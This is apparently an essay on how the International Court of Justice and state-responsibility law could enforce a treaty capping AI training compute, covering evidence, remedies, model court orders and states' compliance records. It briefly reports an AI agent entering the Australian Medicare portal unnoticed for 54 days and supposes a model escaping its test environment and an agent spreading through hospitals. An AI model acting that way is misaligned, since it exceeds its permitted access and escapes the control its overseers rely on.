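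An error of that size would not matter if the suspected run were far above the limit. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times over a 10²⁴ cap, so a claimant whose estimate was three times too high could still win. The error would matter for smaller models that are nearly as capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If that estimate were four times too high, the true figure would be at the cap. As training methods improve, more of the dangerous models will be in this range. The errors Anthropic described all made estimates too high, so a government relying on similar estimates might accuse a developer that had obeyed the treaty.

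The developer may not know the facts either. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. If a court had asked about it during that time, OpenAI would have given an honest but false answer. The absence of an incident report is therefore weak evidence that no incident occurred.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world "can't see" what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These evaluators would make good witnesses, but a lab facing legal action might be less willing to host them.

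Researchers are also trying to produce records that outsiders can trust without seeing secret information. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discuss how to turn an agreement's aims into "concrete, checkable claims". They set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that systems can already keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that cryptography can prove an event to an outsider without revealing the model's weights.

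The ICJ prefers evidence that was made at the time of the events and not prepared for a lawsuit, and records made automatically by chips would fit both preferences. No international court has had to decide a case on such a record. The judges would almost certainly need their own expert to say whether the chips could have produced a false record, and a state that distrusted the chips' manufacturer would dispute the expert's answer.

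### Would the proof arrive in time?

With 10,000 chips, the run finishes in just over two days. Of the urgent decisions discussed above, only the LaGrand order came faster. A full case takes years, and *Bosnia v. Serbia* took fourteen. A court will therefore almost never catch a run in progress. Inspectors might catch one, because the draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach every declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. But somebody would have to tip them off, and a majority of the agency's council would have to approve a surprise inspection.

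A court would mostly be establishing what happened after the fact, so the evidence has to survive until then. A company can delete its training logs in minutes. In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence about the treatment of the Rohingya, and a claimant in an AI case should request a similar order on the day it files, covering logs, code and saved copies of the model. If the defendant then lost them, the judges would have a better reason to infer that they were incriminating than the ICJ had when Serbia withheld parts of its files in the Bosnian genocide case.

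A claimant has more time to gather evidence if it suspects a whole programme rather than a single training run. A government that breaks the limit once will probably do it again, and each run adds to the staff who know about it and the electricity use the government would have to explain.

### Proving a breach and proving a danger

A claimant that proved a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would win under this treaty without showing that the model could hurt anyone. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it partly because outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, but notes that some models trained with little compute could be riskier than others trained with a lot.

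McCandlish gave a recent example, saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had on its own left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. How a company uses its computation also matters, and a single total doesn't show this. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the training that taught OpenAI's o1 to reason probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet improved the model's abilities far more per operation.

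AI companies have proposed limits based on other measurements, such as pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Pretraining loss would also be harder for a court to check than computation, because an expert would need access to the model, while chips and electricity use leave evidence outside the laboratory.

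If there were no cap, or the model stayed under it, a claimant would have to prove the danger directly. It would need to show only a risk of significant harm, but it would still have to prove the facts behind that risk in the ordinary way. The court's treatment of the Congolese death toll suggests that judges would give little weight to a calculated probability of catastrophe. They would more readily accept that a particular model had escaped its test environment on a particular date, that staff had written to their managers about it, and that the company had carried on. Records of these events would be admissions against interest, made at the time by people with direct knowledge. Nearly all of them would be in the company's files, so a claimant would depend on a leak, an inspector or the company's decision to publish.

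## What could a court order?

A claimant that proved its case would get at least a declaration that the defendant had broken the law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out what else the claimant could ask for. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). Governments have never turned them into a treaty, but the ICJ applies much of their content as customary law.

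### What a state owes after a breach

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a state to stop wrongful conduct that is still going on (cessation) and to offer guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". The state must also repair the injury through restitution, compensation or satisfaction (an acknowledgement, apology or similar). It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, so an American president could not plead that Congress had refused to pass the necessary statute.

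The ICJ usually treats its own declaration that a state broke the law as enough satisfaction. It rarely orders guarantees of non-repetition, because it presumes that a state will obey the law once a court has explained it. In the LaGrand case, Germany asked for an assurance that American officials would tell arrested Germans about their right to consular help. The United States described its commitment to a large training programme for police and prosecutors, and the judges held that this was a sufficient general assurance.

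Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. In 1962 the ICJ told Thailand to return any sculptures it had taken from the Preah Vihear temple, and in 2002 it told Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. The equivalent for AI would be deleting a model trained in breach of the agreement. A defendant does not have to make restitution if it is impossible, or if the burden is out of all proportion to what the claimant gains from restitution instead of money. The ICJ let Uruguay keep a pulp mill partly because it thought dismantling the mill would be excessive. The owner of an expensive model would make the same argument, but it is weaker if the model could cause harm that money cannot repair.

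### Two awards and how the judges reached them

Before 2018, the ICJ had set compensation in only two cases, Corfu Channel and Diallo. That year it had to decide how much Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for damaging a wetland. Nicaragua had sent soldiers into Costa Rican territory in 2010 and dug channels, destroying nearly 300 trees and 6.19 hectares of vegetation. Costa Rica asked for $6.7 million, and Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504.

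In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), two reasonable-looking methods of valuing damage to a wetland gave very different results. Costa Rica's experts valued what the wetland had provided, such as timber, carbon storage and habitat, often using prices from studies of ecosystems in other countries. Assuming a fifty-year recovery, they estimated about $2.9 million, including new soil and restoration work. Nicaragua's experts started from the $309 per hectare that Costa Rica pays its own landowners each year to protect habitat. Over twenty to thirty years, that came to between $27,000 and $35,000.

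The judges accepted neither figure. Nicaragua had also produced a "corrected" version of Costa Rica's calculation, which came to $84,296. The court found that this figure undervalued raw materials, biodiversity and carbon storage, and raised it to $120,000 without showing how it calculated the increase. It added $2,708.39 for restoration.

Costa Rica also recovered about $236,000 in expenses, nearly twice what it got for the wetland. The court allowed some of the costs of surveillance flights, satellite images and a dyke, but not the regular salaries of officials Costa Rica would have paid anyway. Under that rule, Australia could not recover most of the cost of its officials' time on the Medicare breach, though it might recover what it paid an outside forensic firm. With interest, the total award came to $378,890.59, which Nicaragua paid in March 2018, according to ESCR-Net's *Certain Activities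 Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*.

The second award was more than 850 times larger. The court had held in 2005 that Uganda was responsible for killings, looting and other violations during the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Congo sought $11.35 billion and got $325 million, about 3 per cent. The award comprised $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, and was payable in five yearly instalments.

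In *Armed Activities* (2022), the International Court of Justice said that it may exceptionally award a "global sum" when an injury is certain but its extent is not. The sum must fall within the range that the evidence suggests and take account of fairness. The court followed the commission that settled claims from the Eritrea–Ethiopia war, which had accepted weaker proof and awarded less in return. Ventura objects that nobody can tell how much of the court's $225 million award was for deaths and how much for injuries or rape, and says a cynic might think the judges had made up the figures.

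The court was stricter about causation. The Congo wanted Uganda to pay for 45 per cent of all the war damage because Uganda had influence over that share of the country. The judges found no basis for this in law or in fact. A claimant therefore could not calculate the United States' share of responsibility for an AI disaster from its share of the world's chips. But the court also said that one contributor may sometimes have to repair all the damage. In Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied, Uganda had to prove that it was not to blame for a given injury. A claimant might argue for the same rule in an AI case because a government controls its data centres at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri, though the judges tied the rule to the duties of an occupying army.

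### Why money suits catastrophes badly

A state that allows a reckless training run owes no compensation if the run causes no damage. A court also may not award punitive damages, so a government that gained a lead in AI by breaking a treaty could pay for the damage and keep the lead.

Court-ordered compensation can be small even for mass deaths. If the whole $225 million awarded for harm to people in the Congo had been for the 10,000 to 15,000 deaths the court accepted, it would have come to $15,000 to $22,500 per death. The real figure must be lower because the award also covered other injuries. At $22,500 per death, compensation for an epidemic that killed ten million people would be $225 billion, roughly a quarter of annual US defence spending. Judges might value lives differently in another case, since the court was not setting a fixed rate, but the prospect of such a bill would not necessarily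 deter a great power.

A large award could ruin a smaller state. In the Uganda case, the judges avoided deciding whether to reduce an award that a state cannot afford, because they were satisfied that Uganda could pay. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the worst AI harms would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy them. Tran considers alternatives such as pooled funds and strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, but doubts that countries in an arms race would agree to them. A pooled fund would help the survivors of a limited disaster. If a disaster killed nearly everyone, there would be almost nobody left to pay or receive compensation, so a claimant that fears this outcome needs an order to prevent it.

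### How judges supervise an order

The ICJ has no inspectors, so it mostly asks governments what they have done. Its January 2020 order on the Rohingya required Myanmar to report within four months and then every six months. In December 2020 the court added a rule under which it elects three judges to monitor each set of provisional measures (Opinio Juris, *New Mechanism at the International Court of Justice*, 2020). This committee examines what the parties submit, reports to the full court and recommends what to do next (International Court of Justice, press release, 2020), but only the full court can take a decision.

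The court has also made reporting more public. Since 2 February 2026, its rules have required it to publish the reports it requests as soon as possible after consulting the parties. If a party objects, the court may decide otherwise. In January 2026, it released Myanmar's twelve reports, almost 1,600 pages, with The Gambia's comments.

According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), states have always complied with orders to report since 2001, but in around half of cases they have not complied with the substance of the measures. A government could therefore report on time while continuing a training run it had been ordered to stop. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) raises the concern that publicity will lead some states to withhold sensitive information and others to write their reports for the press. It also notes that the new rule does not expressly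 give the other side a right to reply. In an AI case, an honest report might describe the accused state's chips and training method, which the state would want to keep secret.

A bigger limit is that the committee and the new rule cover only provisional measures, which end with the final judgment. The Congo asked the court to keep its case open until Uganda had paid. The judges refused, saying that they had never done this in a compensation case and that interest on late payments would be enough. Continuing supervision has worked better where both governments accepted a technical body, as they did with the Trail Smelter operating limits and the expert group on Singapore's land reclamation.

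### A model order

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a state has let a company begin a run of 10²⁵. A court with jurisdiction could order the following:

1. The Respondent shall ensure that the company stops the run within 24 hours and does not continue it at any other site, at home or abroad.
2. The Respondent shall place under seal every copy of the model's weights, including copies saved during training, and shall ensure that nobody uses, copies, transfers or deletes them without the Court's permission.
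3. The Respondent shall, within 72 hours, admit an independent inspector chosen by the Court, and give the inspector access to the chips, electricity records and computing logs.
4. The Respondent shall report on its compliance within seven days and every thirty days after that. The Applicant may comment on each report.
5. The Respondent shall, by means of its own choosing, change its licensing law so that no authority can approve a run above the cap outside the treaty's exemptions.

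The first four paragraphs could form an urgent order. The fifth belongs in the final judgment, because judges are reluctant to grant in an urgent order what a claimant can get only by winning the case.

The precedents for stopping the run are the 1973 order against French nuclear tests and the revoked whaling permits. The inspector could confirm the halt from electricity readings and computing logs. But a company that stopped halfway would already have used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap, and would still have the working models it saved along the way.

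That is why the second paragraph matters most. It follows the 2014 order that made Australia seal the documents its agents had taken from Timor-Leste's lawyer, and the order that Myanmar preserve evidence. Sealing the weights is better than deleting them at this stage because they are evidence, and the court could still order deletion as restitution in its judgment. The inspector could use a digital fingerprint of the sealed files to recognise an exact copy elsewhere, but it would not match a copy trained even slightly further.

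A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If somebody copied it before it was sealed, no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. The order would still be of some use, because running a model that size for many users takes expensive servers, which inspectors can look for. If the company had already published the weights, sealing its own copies would not stop others from using the model.

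Methods are even harder to contain. If the run mattered because it proved that a new training technique works, the engineers would still remember the technique after the files were locked away, and a rival might reproduce it from a few pages of description. The ICJ has never ordered a state to keep a scientific method secret. A claimant could ask for a temporary ban on publishing, but the ban would be hard to enforce and would not stop engineers from taking the method to a new job.

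The third paragraph goes furthest beyond existing practice. In March 2011 the ICJ told Costa Rica and Nicaragua to keep their personnel out of the disputed wetland. It let Costa Rica send environmental staff if it consulted the secretariat of the Ramsar Convention, the treaty on wetlands. The secretariat took part in a two-day inspection the next month. In July 2011 the court told Cambodia and Thailand to admit observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to a disputed border zone, and in May 2024 it told Israel to admit UN-mandated investigators to Gaza. None of these orders gave inspectors access to a private company's computers. But the court's Statute lets it entrust an inquiry to anyone it selects, and compliance would be easy to check because it depends only on whether the inspector is admitted. To protect the defendant's secrets, the inspector should be a neutral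 specialist who reports to the judges in confidence.

Myanmar's six-month reporting interval would be far too long, because a run over the cap can finish within days. Even monthly reports would mainly put the government's account on record, so that the inspector's readings could contradict it.

Courts seldom tell a parliament what to legislate, but they can require a result. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over Nazi crimes. It ordered Italy to make those rulings ineffective, through legislation or another method of its choice. If a state passed a licensing law to comply with a ruling in an AI case, the claimant could read the law, and should also ask how many applications the licensing authority had refused. The law would apply to future training runs but not to existing models.

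### What states may do themselves

If the defendant ignored the ruling, an injured state could take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the defendant to make it comply. Japan, for instance, might suspend a treaty promise to supply chipmaking materials. Refusing visas or restricting exports that no treaty protects is unfriendly but legal, so a state could do either without such a justification.

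The Centre for International Law's text of the articles lists the conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to preserve its rights. Its countermeasures must aim at compliance instead of punishment, be proportionate to the injury, and let the state resume the suspended obligation as far as possible. They may not violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats. They must stop if the defendant has ended the breach and the case is still before a court, but a government that kept the training run going would not have that protection.

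Countermeasures must be proportionate. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into its own canal. The ICJ held in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. In an AI dispute, an embargo on chips for one company's data centres would be easier to justify than one that also stopped hospitals from buying computers. A cyber operation that paused a training run might qualify as a countermeasure if it did no lasting damage. Deleting the model's weights would be much harder to defend, because nobody could reverse it.

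Lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission considered allowing this in 2000, but several governments objected. Its final text mentions only "lawful measures" by such states and does not say which measures are lawful. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States could not take countermeasures on behalf of El Salvador and its neighbours, the alleged victims of Nicaragua's conduct. Supporters point to later practice, above all the freezing of about $300 billion in Russian central bank assets after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although not all the governments involved have justified the freeze as a countermeasure. On cyber operations, Estonia said in 2019 that uninjured states may respond collectively. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support it.

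The main objection to collective countermeasures is that any government could appoint itself both judge and enforcer. That objection is much weaker once a court has found a breach, so the case for allowing them is strongest after a judgment. Under a compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft, members might not need to rely on collective countermeasures, since every member could claim to be injured.

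No court judgment entitles a state to use force. Under the UN Charter, force is lawful only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model may be. Bombing a data centre to stop a run without the Council's authorisation would therefore be illegal, even if the ICJ had ruled against the run. The plea of necessity excuses some breaches committed to avert a "grave and imminent peril". It does not excuse aggression, but it could excuse a smaller breach. For example, if an AI agent were spreading through a country's hospitals and the only way to stop it were to cut a data link that a treaty required the country to keep open, the country could cut the link without first proving that anyone else had broken the law.

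## Do states obey international rulings?

The ICJ cannot enforce the orders described above. Governments still carry out most of its final judgments, often years late, but they obey only about half of its urgent orders. The great powers comply much less often when a ruling affects their security.

### What the studies count

Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) examined the court's judgments from 1946 to 2003. In 27 cases, a judgment on the merits required a state to do something. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang's *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025) quotes her conclusion that states openly disregarded only four judgments, in the Corfu Channel, Icelandic fisheries, Tehran hostages and Nicaragua cases. Some of those defendants eventually gave way. Albania settled the Corfu Channel claim in the 1990s, more than forty years after it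 lost.

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, examined whether the losing state in each of fourteen judgments had accepted the ruling as final and made a reasonable, good-faith effort to carry it out. He found problems in five. Where he had little information and nobody had complained, he assumed the state had complied.

Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams used a stricter test in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), counting any delay of more than a year as non-compliance. Llamzon (*Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, 2007) objects that this test counts slow successes as failures. For example, Nigeria lost the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002 and withdrew its troops in 2006. Ginsburg and McAdams list the case as non-compliance, while Llamzon lists it as full compliance. Llamzon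 treats compliance as a matter of degree and reserves "defiance" for states that reject a ruling as invalid and refuse to carry it out.

*Why Comply?* (Jones, 2012) uses the most lenient test, counting a state as non-compliant only if it refuses a ruling completely and permanently. A state could therefore evade a ruling forever and still count as compliant, as long as it never said it was doing so. The most recent count, Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, is much less reassuring.

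| Study | Judgments covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27 cases, 1946–2003 | Open disregard in four, none after 1986 |
| Paulson | 14 judgments, 1987–2004 | Problems in five |
| Ginsburg and McAdams | The court's cases up to 2004 | Compliance from 40 to 85.7 per cent, depending on how the defendant had consented |
| Llamzon | Judgments after the Nicaragua case, up to 2007 | Substantial compliance with almost all; no defiance |
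| Jones | Judgments on the merits, 1986–2010 | No outright refusal |
| Webb | 20 judgments in about a decade, up to 2024 | Five full, four partial, four none; five required nothing |

Much of the difference between Webb's and Paulson's findings comes from how they treat judgments that required nothing of states. Webb's categories cover eighteen of her twenty judgments. Thirteen of those required something, and states fully complied with five, or 38 per cent. Counting the five that required nothing as successes would raise the rate to 56 per cent. Paulson's fourteen judgments include at least two that required nothing.

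The count also depends on when it is made. Webb lists a March 2023 judgment that required the United States to compensate Iran as a failure because nobody had reported any talks by that October. She also lists the whaling judgment as a failure because Japan started a new programme, although it had cancelled the one the court condemned.

States have always complied less often with urgent orders than with final judgments. Schulte called the record on urgent orders "far from satisfactory" in 2004, but many of the defendants she studied could argue that such orders were not binding. The LaGrand judgment established in 2001 that they are, yet *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* puts compliance since then at about 50 per cent and falling.

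Compliance figures are best for the law of the sea. Webb counts fifteen UNCLOS cases that reached a final ruling, and the loser appears to have defied the ruling in only one. She suggests these disputes are often technical and concern a single issue, such as a boundary or the release of a seized ship.

### Why the averages mislead

States mostly consent to cases they could tolerate losing, and some withdraw their consent when a case threatens to do them more harm. The average compliance rate in decided cases is therefore a poor guide to a case that the defendant never wanted. Suppose governments obey 90 per cent of the rulings that do them little harm and 20 per cent of those that do them serious harm. If nine in ten rulings do little harm, the overall compliance rate is 83 per cent, but a claimant whose case would seriously harm the defendant has only a 20 per cent chance of seeing the ruling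 obeyed.

Ginsburg and McAdams's data suggest that states comply more often when both sides have agreed to submit the case. According to figures that Llamzon quotes, states complied in 85.7 per cent of such cases, compared with 60 per cent of those brought under a treaty's dispute clause and 40 per cent of those brought under optional clause declarations. Compliance was most likely when the defendant had not contested jurisdiction.

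Llamzon doubts that the form of consent matters, because three of Paulson's five problem cases came to the court by special agreement, meaning that both sides had agreed to submit them. That argument counts only the failures, but the rest of Paulson's sample also supports it. Three of the five cases submitted by special agreement ran into trouble, compared with two of the nine that one side brought alone. The three were about a populated border, a strip of the Sahara and a half-built dam, so the difficulty of carrying out the ruling may matter more than how the case began, though fourteen cases are too few to settle the question.

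The recent decline in compliance may also reflect harder cases rather than less obedient states. The court issued eight provisional measures orders in the year to July 2024, according to Garay and colleagues, compared with ten in its first fifty years. States now use treaty clauses to sue governments over wars those governments are still fighting.

### Nicaragua against the United States

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 for arming the contra rebels and mining its harbours. Three days earlier, Washington had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, but the judges held it to the six months' notice it had promised for such changes. After losing on jurisdiction that November, the United States refused to take any further part. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had used force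 unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs. It told the United States to stop and said it owed reparation. The House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in contra aid two days before the judgment, and the aid went ahead that autumn.

Nicaragua turned to the Security Council. In July and October 1986, eleven of the fifteen members supported draft resolutions calling for compliance with the ruling, and the United States vetoed both. The General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to 3. Nicaragua also filed a claim for compensation, but in 1990 its voters elected a government that wanted American aid, and in September 1991 that government dropped the case.

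### When domestic courts refuse

In the Avena case, the US president tried to comply with the ruling but failed. Mexico complained that American officials had not told Mexican citizens on death row about their right to consular help, the same breach as in the LaGrand case. In March 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 of them.

President George W. Bush told state courts in February 2005 to give effect to the judgment. A week later, his administration withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. Llamzon wrote in 2007 that the case gave good cause for optimism. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed José Medellín that August, despite a new ICJ order, and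 has since executed several of the others.

A country's own courts can prevent it from complying with a ruling, as happened in Italy. After the ICJ ruled in 2012 that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity, the Italian parliament changed the law to comply. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the change in 2014 because it denied the victims of Nazi crimes any remedy. Germany sued again in 2022. The Italian government then set up a fund for the victims, and Germany withdrew its request for an urgent order.

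### States that stay away

The arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, and called the ruling "null and void". Rodrigo Duterte, the new Philippine president, shelved the ruling in the hope of better relations with China. China has at times let Filipino fishers return to Scarborough Shoal, which it took over in 2012, but in 2023 the Philippine coastguard found a 300-metre floating barrier there and cut it.

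Russia also did not take part when the Netherlands sued over the *Arctic Sunrise*, the Greenpeace ship that Russian agents seized in 2013 after a protest at an oil platform. ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ship and the thirty people on board in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia ignored the order, but an amnesty freed the thirty within weeks and the ship left the following year. In 2017 arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million. In 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million. Webb counts this case among the successes.

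Paulson cites a study that found some form of non-appearance in ten of the 28 cases that reached a significant stage at the ICJ between 1947 and 1987. Webb adds that Kenya, Venezuela and Russia have since failed to appear. A government that stays away avoids endorsing the court, but it also leaves the judges with only the other side's evidence and arguments. A boycott suggests to the claimant that the state may also reject the ruling, as France, Iceland, Iran, the United States and China all did in cases they had boycotted.

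### The orders against Russia, Myanmar and Israel

In March 2022, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia could not take the decision into account because it had not consented. Russia had still not obeyed the order when the judges later decided that they could not rule on whether the invasion was lawful. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?* (2024) therefore examines how long the order remained binding.

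According to Garay and colleagues, Myanmar reported on time and issued presidential directives to its officials, but its forces kept attacking the Rohingya. They also conclude that Israel has not complied with any of the court's three 2024 orders on Gaza, the last of which required it to halt its offensive in Rafah. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights group, also alleges non-compliance in its report on the orders. Israel said the Rafah order did not cover its operation, because it read the order as banning only attacks that could lead to the destruction of the Palestinians in Gaza.

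### The Security Council's unused power

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that has won a judgment may ask the Security Council to enforce it. The Council may recommend or impose measures "if it deems necessary". Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never done so. Llamzon notes that the article mentions only "judgments", so it may not cover urgent orders.

States seldom ask the UN Security Council to enforce a ruling of the International Court of Justice, as Article 94 of the UN Charter allows. Britain did in 1951, after Iran ignored an urgent order about the nationalisation of a British oil company, and the Council took no decisive action. In 2002 Honduras complained to the Council that El Salvador was delaying the marking of their border. The Council imposed nothing, but Llamzon thinks the complaint pushed El Salvador back into talks, and the two countries finished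 marking the border in 2006. The threat of Council action can work against a state that has no veto and is not protected by a state that has one. Webb calls Article 94 "a dead letter", which is true against the United States or China because both can veto enforcement.

Garay and colleagues want other governments to act when a state ignores a ruling of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). They argue that every state has an interest in compliance, because the court offers a peaceful alternative to war, and that any state may therefore take countermeasures against one that disobeys. They also suggest blocking that state's candidates for the ICJ bench. Under the court's Statute, a decision binds only the parties to the case, but Garay and colleagues reply that the duty to comply can still be owed to all other states. The argument is ingenious and may appeal to governments that already want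 to act, but it does not reduce the harm they would risk by retaliating against a great power.

### Why states comply at all

One explanation for why states comply is that they want to protect their reputations. Jones points to Namibia, which lost a river island to Botswana in 1999 and promised, as a law-abiding nation, to accept the verdict. Neighbours have a stronger motive to comply, because a government that ignores one border ruling can hardly expect the other side to respect the next.

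Another explanation is that a ruling lets each side predict what the other will do. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* argues that this can produce compliance even when the tribunal cannot punish anyone. Suppose two states each want an island worth 10 to them. If both insist on having it, they fight and each loses 5. If one insists and the other yields, they get 10 and 0. A state that expects the other to insist is therefore better off yielding, and a ruling can create that expectation by awarding the island to one of them.

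*The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995) attributes much non-compliance to unclear rules and a lack of means, which suggests that helping states comply may work better than punishing them. After the Bakassi judgment, the UN Secretary-General mediated, and a joint commission marked the border between Cameroon and Nigeria, oversaw the withdrawal of troops and addressed the situation of the people affected. Burkina Faso and Mali needed Swiss funding and a satellite to mark their border.

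Sceptics answer that states comply when somebody penalises refusal. *Adjudication and the International Order* starts from the fact that judges have no state apparatus behind them and must rely on other forces. After the ICJ told Serbia in 2007 to hand over the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić for trial, the European Union applied such a force by making Serbia's progress towards membership depend on his arrest. Serbia arrested him in May 2011 and became a candidate for membership the following March.

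Each of the four explanations fits some cases. Reputation alone did not restrain the United States in 1986 or China in 2016, and clear information helps only if both sides would rather settle than go on fighting.

### The record of the states that lead in AI

| State | Ruling | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nicaragua (1986) | It boycotted the merits, vetoed enforcement and paid nothing |
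| United States | LaGrand order (1999) | Arizona executed the prisoner |
| United States | Avena (2004) | The president tried to comply; Texas executed several of the prisoners |
| United States | Order to exempt humanitarian goods from sanctions on Iran (2018) | It announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty behind the case |
| China | South China Sea (2016) | It boycotted the case and rejected the award |
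| France | Nuclear Tests order (1973) | It ignored the order |
| Japan | Whaling (2014) | It cancelled the programme and started a smaller one |
| Britain | Chagos marine reserve award (2015) | Webb counts it among those apparently obeyed |
| India | *Enrica Lexie* award (2020) | Its Supreme Court dropped the charges against two Italian marines, as the award required |

The United States has three times left the agreement that gave the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction after the court ruled against it, in 1985, 2005 and 2018. It has accepted other rulings, including one in 1984 that set a sea boundary with Canada at both countries' request. China's record is much shorter because the People's Republic has never been a party to a contentious case at the ICJ, but in 2016 it rejected outright an arbitral tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

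The most encouraging American example comes from trade law. In 2003 the World Trade Organization ruled against President Bush's tariffs on steel. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, many of them from politically important states, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. The threat of penalties changed American policy, but it also gave the United States a reason to disable the organisation's appeal body. From 2017 it blocked new appointments to that body, which stopped working two years later.

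### Would a government obey a ruling on frontier AI?

A ruling on a training run would meet few of the conditions that have helped bring about compliance in the past. The defendant state would probably be in court against its will, and its armed forces might want the model. The developer's investors would lose money if the run stopped, and rivals abroad might not have to stop.

The argument that courts help states coordinate depends on how governments see the AI race. Suppose that racing while a rival pauses is worth 10 to a government, pausing together 8, racing together 2, and pausing while the rival races 0. Each government then gains by racing whatever the other does, and a ruling without penalties won't change its choice. If both come to fear an accident so much that pausing together is worth 12, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A court could then help a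 great deal, for instance by finding that a suspected secret training run never happened.

One advantage of a compute cap is that nobody would have to argue about what a court order enforcing it means. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan boats in Nicaraguan waters, and Colombian representatives replied that the judges had never told their navy to leave. An order to "supervise frontier AI adequately" would invite the same response, but an order to shut down a named training run would not.

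Compliance with a ruling on frontier AI would be harder to see than in a border case, where anyone can tell whether the soldiers have left. Webb makes a good case for patience with final judgments, because governments may need time to win over their parliaments and courts. Bakassi was still valuable to Cameroon in 2006, but a company can finish a training run and copy the model within days, so delayed compliance with an AI ruling could come too late.

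An American president who wanted to obey a ruling could also run into the *Medellín* problem. Without a statute or a treaty that American courts could apply directly, a company might persuade a judge that an ICJ judgment gave the president no power to stop its training run. Congress would have to pass such a statute before the dispute, because afterwards the company would lobby against it. China's courts would be unlikely to block the leadership from complying, but nobody outside the leadership could use them to force it to comply.

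Smaller AI powers that rely on foreign chips, foreign investment or an alliance have more to lose from defying a ruling, as Serbia did. An order about a data centre in the Netherlands or Japan would be much more likely to be obeyed than one about a data centre in Texas.

### What a ruling can do when the loser disobeys

Defenders of international courts argue that a ruling can make a policy harder to pursue, delay it, win over allies or strengthen its opponents at home, even if the government never obeys. The evidence for each effect is uneven.

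The clearest evidence is that international rulings can delay state action. The ICJ issued an urgent order in the Avena case in 2003, and no US state executed any of the Mexican prisoners in the case before the final judgment. In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor spared one of them, Osbaldo Torres, after the State Department asked him to take the ICJ's judgment into account. But urgent orders did not stop the French nuclear tests, the LaGrand execution or the invasion of Ukraine.

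The South China Sea award helped the Philippines win firmer diplomatic support from other governments, but China did not withdraw its ships. The United States, which had taken no position on many of the disputed claims, aligned its policy with the award in 2020. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, later took the award up again.

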